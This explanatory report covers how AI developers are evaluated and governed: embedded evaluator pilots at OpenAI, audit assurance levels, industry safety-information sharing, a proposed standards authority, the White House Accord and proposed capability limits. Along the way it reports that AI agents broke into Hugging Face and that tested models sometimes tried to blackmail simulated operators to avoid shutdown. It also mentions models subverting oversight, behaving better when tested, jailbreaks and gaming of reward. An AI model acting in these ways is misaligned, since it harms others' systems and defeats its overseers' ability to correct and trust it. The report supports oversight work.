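Developers use new models inside the company long before the public can. A model with harmful aims could start running there without permission, or tamper with its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do after an alarm. Nobody can learn this from the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

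The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its models, so a check of the final version would have come after the damage.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists what embedded evaluators should check. It concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. A developer should be able to show that:

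- training did not reward subversion
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- the model has never attempted it during use inside the company
- the company would detect reasoning that led towards it

Evaluators who have only the finished model can test whether it misbehaves. To check the company's other safety claims, they need training records, logs of internal use and a look at the company's monitoring. Whether they can trust a claim that the model has behaved well in internal use depends partly on how good that monitoring is. If a model has attempted subversion three times, and the monitors have an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, there is a one-in-eight chance that the company has noticed nothing and honestly reports a clean record.

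Apollo Research accepts that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders could. But detecting a model that secretly pursues its own goals takes different skills from building one, and an outside organisation can use those skills at several developers. This arrangement works only if outside review becomes normal, since one cooperative company would not give an evaluator enough work. An outsider can also study a developer's secrets and publish only the conclusion, so the public no longer has to rely on the developer's own account.

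Embedding may make evaluators less independent, because an evaluator who needs the company's permission to come back next year has a reason not to embarrass it. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal with many outside auditors who see less but are more independent.

### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out what a full audit of a frontier developer would involve. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or the non-profit research lab Transluce, all of which might gain work from such audits. The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the company's claims about itself and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

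Their four levels of assurance tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to aim for this soon.
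- Levels 3 and 4, which are still out of reach, leave auditors with even less to take on trust. Only level 4 would rule out serious deception.

A company could therefore pass a level 1 audit honestly performed by good auditors and still have misled them about something important.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose their financial ties. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. All auditors would work on standard terms, so a company could not shop around for a lenient one. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen the audit if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

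Most of the methods for protecting secrets during these audits come from other industries. A company might show its most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some material was too sensitive even for them, an AI system could summarise it for them, although they would then have to trust the summary. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, received the full version.

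Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An embedded evaluator is much more likely to notice such a change than an auditor who visits once a year.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation into the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face fell far short of this. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and METR published the findings in August. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation of the breach, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report.

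The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

Without the main model, the researchers could not rerun the episode with one change, such as a clearer instruction, to see whether it would have stopped the agents. That made it harder to find out why the break-in happened and whether it could happen again. Agreeing on the questions in advance also limited the investigation, because investigators often learn what to ask only after seeing the evidence.

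### The promises of September

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman responded the same day by promising that OpenAI would do so too. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, also cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as calls for embedding evaluators.

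The letter appeared six days after the pledges, with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to speak candidly and privately with relevant staff. The main exception would be for data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

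Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the pledges but warns that the evaluations could achieve little if evaluators don't have enough access and resources, or if developers largely ignore the findings when making decisions.

Later that month, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Goyal and colleagues cite the partnership in their discussion of embedding. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and prompted calls for new regulation. Outsiders would have struggled to measure this speedup by testing Anthropic's public models, because it happens inside the company.

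### The four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the pilots from the evaluators' side. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from the parties' announcements.

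| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | A first phase on one training run, with a test of OpenAI's monitoring planned | Staff on site for six weeks from early December, with a fuller study intended in early 2027 |
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
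| Access | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, monitoring records and some researchers | The internal workings of models, through Goodfire's own software | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Control of the work and its publication | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings as it goes | METR sets its own priorities within the run, access and resources agreed with OpenAI | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal models |

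Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding good results. It can also teach the model to game its scoring, one of the faults OpenAI's alignment tests should detect. Transluce will judge those tests, not the models themselves. If the tests are poor, a good score is little evidence that a model is free of such faults.

The pilots give evaluators far more time than the Hugging Face investigation did. Six people working for four months can put in about 500 working days, compared with 18 for three people over six days. The pilots also give evaluators access to things unavailable through a public service, such as versions of a model from partway through training.

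OpenAI describes the programme as a beginning. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

The pilots don't match what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access and must approve each member of its team. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people entering its offices. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

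Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, thinks people should welcome the pilots but also say plainly that they break Altman's pledge. He considers the evaluators credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. But OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. This looks to him like a retreat from that stronger pledge, though he hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

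### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while discussions continued.

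Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI meant to start with a narrow scope and widen it later. But Apollo has only four months, so a slow start could leave it too little time for the rest.

The narrower scope would badly weaken the assessment. Apollo planned to check all four of its claims about subversion. It might learn from part of one model's training whether OpenAI rewarded subversion at that stage, but not whether the model had attempted subversion while employees were using it or whether another part of training had rewarded it. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's original terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

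The dispute also matters for regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside evaluators instead. If OpenAI can narrow an evaluation after announcing it, lawmakers have less reason to accept that alternative.

### Talking to the staff

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, for example by pointing out tests that their colleagues distrust. Von Arx told NPR that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

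Apollo's agreement with OpenAI makes conversations between evaluators and employees difficult. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. An employee who wants to criticise a manager would therefore have to do it with the company's knowledge. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

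Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and from mistakes by someone with incomplete information. It also lets OpenAI block publication of a true statement that Apollo can't prove independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

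OpenAI has also dismissed researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR, a charge they dispute. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, even when they are allowed to discuss it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November pilots unacceptable.

Companies have good reasons to control what evaluators learn. METR has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an evaluator who moves between competitors could reveal one company's plans to another, even by accident. But a company can protect its plans by restricting what evaluators do with information, without knowing which employees spoke to them. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be able to talk privately with relevant staff and to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. Employees would need protection too, and the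 British committee found that the United Kingdom's protections for them were too weak.

### Who pays

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI pays only for computing, equipment and a place to work. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow payment that does not depend on the findings. But it says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and should be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report.

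This condition would rule out some likely candidates. A consulting firm such as Accenture would fail it if it also earned significant fees from Anthropic for other work. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers make their models safer, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its work for OpenAI is still closer to consulting than to auditing.

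Evaluators who refuse developers' money need other funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with AI safety among its priorities. The same people also move between evaluators, donors and companies. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a philanthropic fund.

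Donors who fear AI have little reason to want evaluators to go easy on developers, so their money is more likely to influence which dangers evaluators study. If most evaluators rely on similar donors, they may all look for models that plot against their makers and neglect, say, discrimination or fraud. Bak-Coleman regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crankish, so he would probably consider this a serious bias, while people who share the donors' fears would see it as a sensible priority. The forum's ban on developers owning evaluators would not fix it, but having evaluators with different funding would help.

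Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is to charge every frontier developer a fee and have an independent body assign the auditors. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company accountants in the United States. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

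### Who picks the questions

A developer can influence an evaluation by choosing what the evaluators see, even if it doesn't alter their conclusions. Suppose a company has done ten training runs, two of which taught models to deceive their overseers. If the company knows which two and selects the runs for review, it can leave them out. If the evaluators instead pick three runs at random, they have a 53% chance of including at least one of the two.

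METR's agreement lets it choose its own searches and experiments, but only within one reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest. That run is a sensible place to start, and its size makes it harder to dismiss as a hand-picked easy case. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and it can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can still refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

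### Who may publish

The AI Evaluator Forum would let a developer redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce allows redaction on broader grounds, covering intellectual property "and other non-public information", which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to remove something merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind an unfavourable conclusion. Readers would then have to decide whether to believe Apollo without seeing that evidence.

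Both organisations can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. It helps readers judge a report, which is much less reassuring if OpenAI removed the main evidence than if it removed a few product names. However, readers still can't see the removed material itself.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to justify. Evaluators went inside OpenAI largely because dangers can arise before a model's release, yet Transluce is allowed to publish only what it learns about released models. If it finds that an internal model deceives its overseers, it can tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report. The public, other developers and regulators would have to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

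## What rival developers share and promise each other

If Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's unreleased models deceives its overseers, Google and Anthropic will hear about it only if OpenAI tells them. They would want to know, because their models are trained in similar ways and may have the same fault. Rivals can promise to warn one another, hire auditors or slow down, but a promise restrains a company only if others can see the company break it and the company faces consequences for doing so.

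### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry group, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three kinds of information:

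- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model breaks its own rules, and ways of tampering with training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can pass on the names of suspected attackers or the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

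The Forum had first tried the idea on material members were publishing anyway, such as jailbreaks Anthropic had found. It made sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about them.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" requests, which may be harmless from a student but dangerous from an attacker.

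These are the Forum's own statements, and they are very general. They don't include how many warnings members sent, who sent them, or how long the recipients took to fix anything. The text of the agreement is private, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that receives warnings but never sends any.

A member that withholds what it finds while the others share would do well. Suppose that each of the six companies finds one flaw. A company loses 3 units by sharing its flaw, because sharing takes staff time and exposes a weakness to rivals. It gains 2 units from each flaw it hears about. If everyone shares, each company gets 5 × 2 − 3 = 7. A company that withholds while the others share gets 10. If they all withhold, they get nothing. The numbers are invented, but if a company loses anything by sharing, it does better by withholding, whatever the others do.

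The usual remedy for members that don't contribute is to cut them off. The Forum runs the channel, so it could count what each company sends, but it can't easily distinguish a company that is hiding a flaw from one that has found none. It could still publish yearly totals and the typical time to a fix, which would reveal no secrets and would let outsiders judge whether the exchange is more than a formality.

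All four developers involved in the break-ins of 2026 belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's public announcement. Private warnings may also have passed through the Forum, but a company outside it could have acted on the same announcement.

The Forum's small membership is also a weakness because Moonshot and DeepSeek don't belong to it, and their models could have flaws similar to those found in other companies' models. The strings of characters that Seger and colleagues described, for example, worked on models from several developers. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies, starting with a voluntary pilot.

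### Sharing, reporting and responding

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum explained why it doesn't want its exchange to double as a way of reporting accidents to governments. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the three activities named in its title, which people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
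|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | All the time, mostly before anything goes wrong | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone notices the incident |
| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | A developer tells an authority, usually because it has to | The developer's own staff, with outside help if they need it |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let the authority see what is going wrong | To stop the damage and recover |
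| Example | Sending a jailbreak to a rival | Telling the European Commission about serious harm | Cutting off an agent's internet access |

The Forum fears that if a company must file a formal report whenever it mentions a problem to its peers, its lawyers will tell staff to mention fewer problems. It also warns against definitions so broad that authorities receive many trivial reports, and against deadlines that leave a company too little time to find the cause. Mandatory reporting achieves little if the recipients can't act on the reports.

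These are reasonable points, and Microsoft makes a similar one when it asks for a protected channel for near misses. But the Forum's members would have to follow the reporting rules, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The Forum would leave less serious events to voluntary sharing, which means someone has to decide which events are less serious. Google judged that its model's break-ins at three companies did not require public disclosure, but a regulator might well have disagreed.

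The agreement also restricts members to using what they learn for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and finding vulnerabilities in a company's own systems. The restriction matters for competition law because rivals who receive a warning about a dangerous ability also learn how far a competitor has got. Outsiders cannot check whether a recipient's safety team keeps these warnings from its product managers.

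### The distillation case

In April 2026, members used the Forum to counter Chinese companies that were distilling American models. To distill a model this way, a company opens many accounts, asks an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company that spreads its requests over three services may look like an ordinary customer to each, but the three can spot the pattern if they share information.

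Distillation fits the agreement if the Forum treats accounts opened under false pretences as unauthorised access, one of its listed threats. Distillation is also a safety concern, because a distilled copy may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and the copy's maker may publish the weights.

The evidence for this argument is mixed. Kimi K3 failed at advanced hacking, which suggests that a copy can lack the most dangerous skills. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers. If so, the model learned from Claude only what Claude's filters allowed.

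The companies have a plain commercial motive to block copying, because a cheap copy takes customers from the original whether or not it is dangerous. If safety came first, they would concentrate on accounts that were collecting answers about hacking or biology, whereas companies putting sales first would block anyone who copied anything useful. They could settle which motive came first by publishing what kinds of answers the blocked accounts were after.

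The case does show that rivals can work together quickly against a common opponent. But it is weak evidence that members report flaws in their own models, because doing so causes them some embarrassment, whereas reporting a Chinese developer for copying has no downside for them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The best public example of rivals examining each other is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its models' outer safeguards so that filters would not interrupt the other's tests.

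OpenAI measured how often Claude models and its own models made up facts when they couldn't look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. Which behavior is better depends on the user. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 40 wrong. The first makes a quarter as many mistakes but gives only 20 correct answers, compared with 50 from the second.

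The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

Anthropic mainly tested for harmful behavior in simulated situations. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to avoid being shut down, and all except o3 were somewhat inclined to flatter users.

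Each company therefore published findings that favoured its rival, which makes the results more believable. A competitor is also a demanding examiner in some ways, because it has the skill and computing power and doesn't depend on the other company for its next contract. However, each knew the other was writing a report too, which gave both a reason to be polite.

The exercise was limited. All the models were already on sale, so no release depended on the results. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had replaced its models with GPT-5. OpenAI also warned against reading the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models far better than the other's. Neither could study the other's training, monitoring or internal use, all of which embedded evaluators want to see.

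The arrangement also depended on goodwill. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety testing but was free to end that too.

### A regulator run by the industry

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. It would have enough money to hire the best experts and pay for large-scale testing, with most of the funding coming from the industry.

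Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still being planned in early December.

They first wanted a body under federal supervision. The White House drafted an executive order to create one but dropped it after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, according to the Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

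The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some, but members of the group doubt that the Center has the resources for all the tests that frontier models need.

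The Authority is modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. It works under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join | The founders have not settled who may or must join |
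| Rules | FINRA proposes a rule, and the SEC publishes it for comment and can reject it | The Authority would set standards without a government's approval |
| Discipline | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a court | The founders have not set out any powers |
| Oversight | The SEC inspects FINRA and can limit or revoke its powers | No public body would supervise it |

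*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) confirms the gaps in enforcement and oversight, which are serious because FINRA's strength comes from the law. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas an AI developer that the Authority expelled could keep selling its models. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so customers can find out who has broken the rules.

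In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, which made FINRA's dependence on the SEC even clearer. A private body that could drive AI companies out of business without any public check would face a similar challenge, so the Authority probably can't have both strong powers and freedom from government.

It could gain some power without a law if others relied on its judgement. Insurers might charge more to cover uncertified models, or government departments might buy only from members, which would make expulsion expensive. Rivals would also have more reason to complain that three market leaders were deciding who could compete.

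Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but writes that "the dispute is over who writes them". The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Its founders don't expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round, although a capable enough model could bring them in later. That would spare small developers the expense, but they would still face standards that others wrote.

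The choice of leaders could also create conflicts of interest. The names under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject well. But METR audits frontier developers, and the Authority would certify auditors, so Barnes would need to stay out of decisions about METR. Christiano would likewise need to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

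The Frontier Model Forum also set out to develop common practices. One person who had worked with it had a more basic doubt, which was that companies and officials sometimes answer public worry by founding another organisation. The companies can best answer this doubt by giving the Authority power to publish a finding against one of its founders.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, while the Authority was taking shape, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company leaders were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, did not sign.

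Each company promised four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes:

1. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
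3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will check them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that the measures might one day become law.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

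On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The second and fourth layers should make such warnings harder to dismiss, because the people who raise them would have a route to the board. But OpenAI's board already had an independent safety committee before the break-ins, so having one was not enough, and what the committee is told matters more.

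The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on those set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to board review is weaker, because each company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

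Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the audit is any good. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board.

The signatories also left "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report. The developer could then say it had kept its promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties and outside review of their work. She runs a company that sells such audits, so stricter rules might bring it customers, but her example doesn't depend on that. OpenAI has already presented its pilots with Apollo Research and others as part of meeting the Accord,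 though Apollo considers the terms too weak for a credible evaluation.

According to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, nobody knows what penalty a company would face for missing a deadline. The government could still act against the company, since the administration showed in June 2026 that it could hold back a model without a specific law. But a penalty that officials improvise is a poor deterrent, because a company can't tell which failures will trigger it.

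The Dumfries House Principles are weaker still. King Charles III invited technology leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles after two months of talks. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed them in early December. They promised to protect the environment, keep people in control and make models "safe, honest and transparent by design".

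LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Outsiders would also struggle to identify a breach. Every current model sometimes gives false answers, so a critic could say that all the signatories broke the promise of honesty immediately, and the companies could reply that they designed their models to be honest. A company that ignored the principles would risk some embarrassment, mainly in Britain.

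### Promises to slow down

A promise to slow down would require the companies to give up more. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He had concluded that Anthropic's attempt to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, was no longer enough. On 23 September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down too.

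Outsiders can't easily check either statement. Amodei writes that "progress will still seem fast" even after a slowdown. By December Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody outside the company could tell whether a slowdown had delayed it. To measure a slowdown, observers would need a record of how fast the company had planned to go.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. This gives Amodei's competitors a reason to suspect the terms, even if he is sincere.

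Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

This is the reasoning of the two-company game, in which a company that is careful alone gets the worst result. It also shows how weak a unilateral promise can be. Anthropic had published its policy, so everyone could see the change, but it could rewrite the promise before it ever had to keep it. The decision hurt Anthropic's reputation. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.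 No customer or regulator could demand that Anthropic restore the commitment.

Amodei has since put more weight on law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, divides Amodei's principles for legislation into five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. A law would remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own commitment, because competitors would have to stop as well.

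OpenAI made a related proposal on 30 November. Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Such a limit needs a measure that every company can apply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the n words that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

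perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has four words, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and the companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity without further safeguards.

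The measure takes little computing power, and it usually improves smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, so a company could tell in advance that a model was approaching a limit. But all the companies would have to use the same passages and count words in the same way. They would also have to keep the passages secret, because a model trained on them would predict them too well.

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. One model could therefore be far more dangerous than another with the same perplexity. Reinforcement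 learning can also teach models to game their scoring.

Kaplan's objection is strong against using perplexity as the only measure. The companies could combine perplexity with tests of dangerous abilities and a limit on the computing power they use for reinforcement learning. Each addition would make the rule harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic published its figures, which at least gave outsiders something to compare with its later models. Neither company has proposed a penalty for crossing a limit. An agreement to hold back models would also raise the antitrust problems that the Senate bill tries to solve.

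Congress could attach penalties to many of these promises. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would use independent organisations to check the companies.

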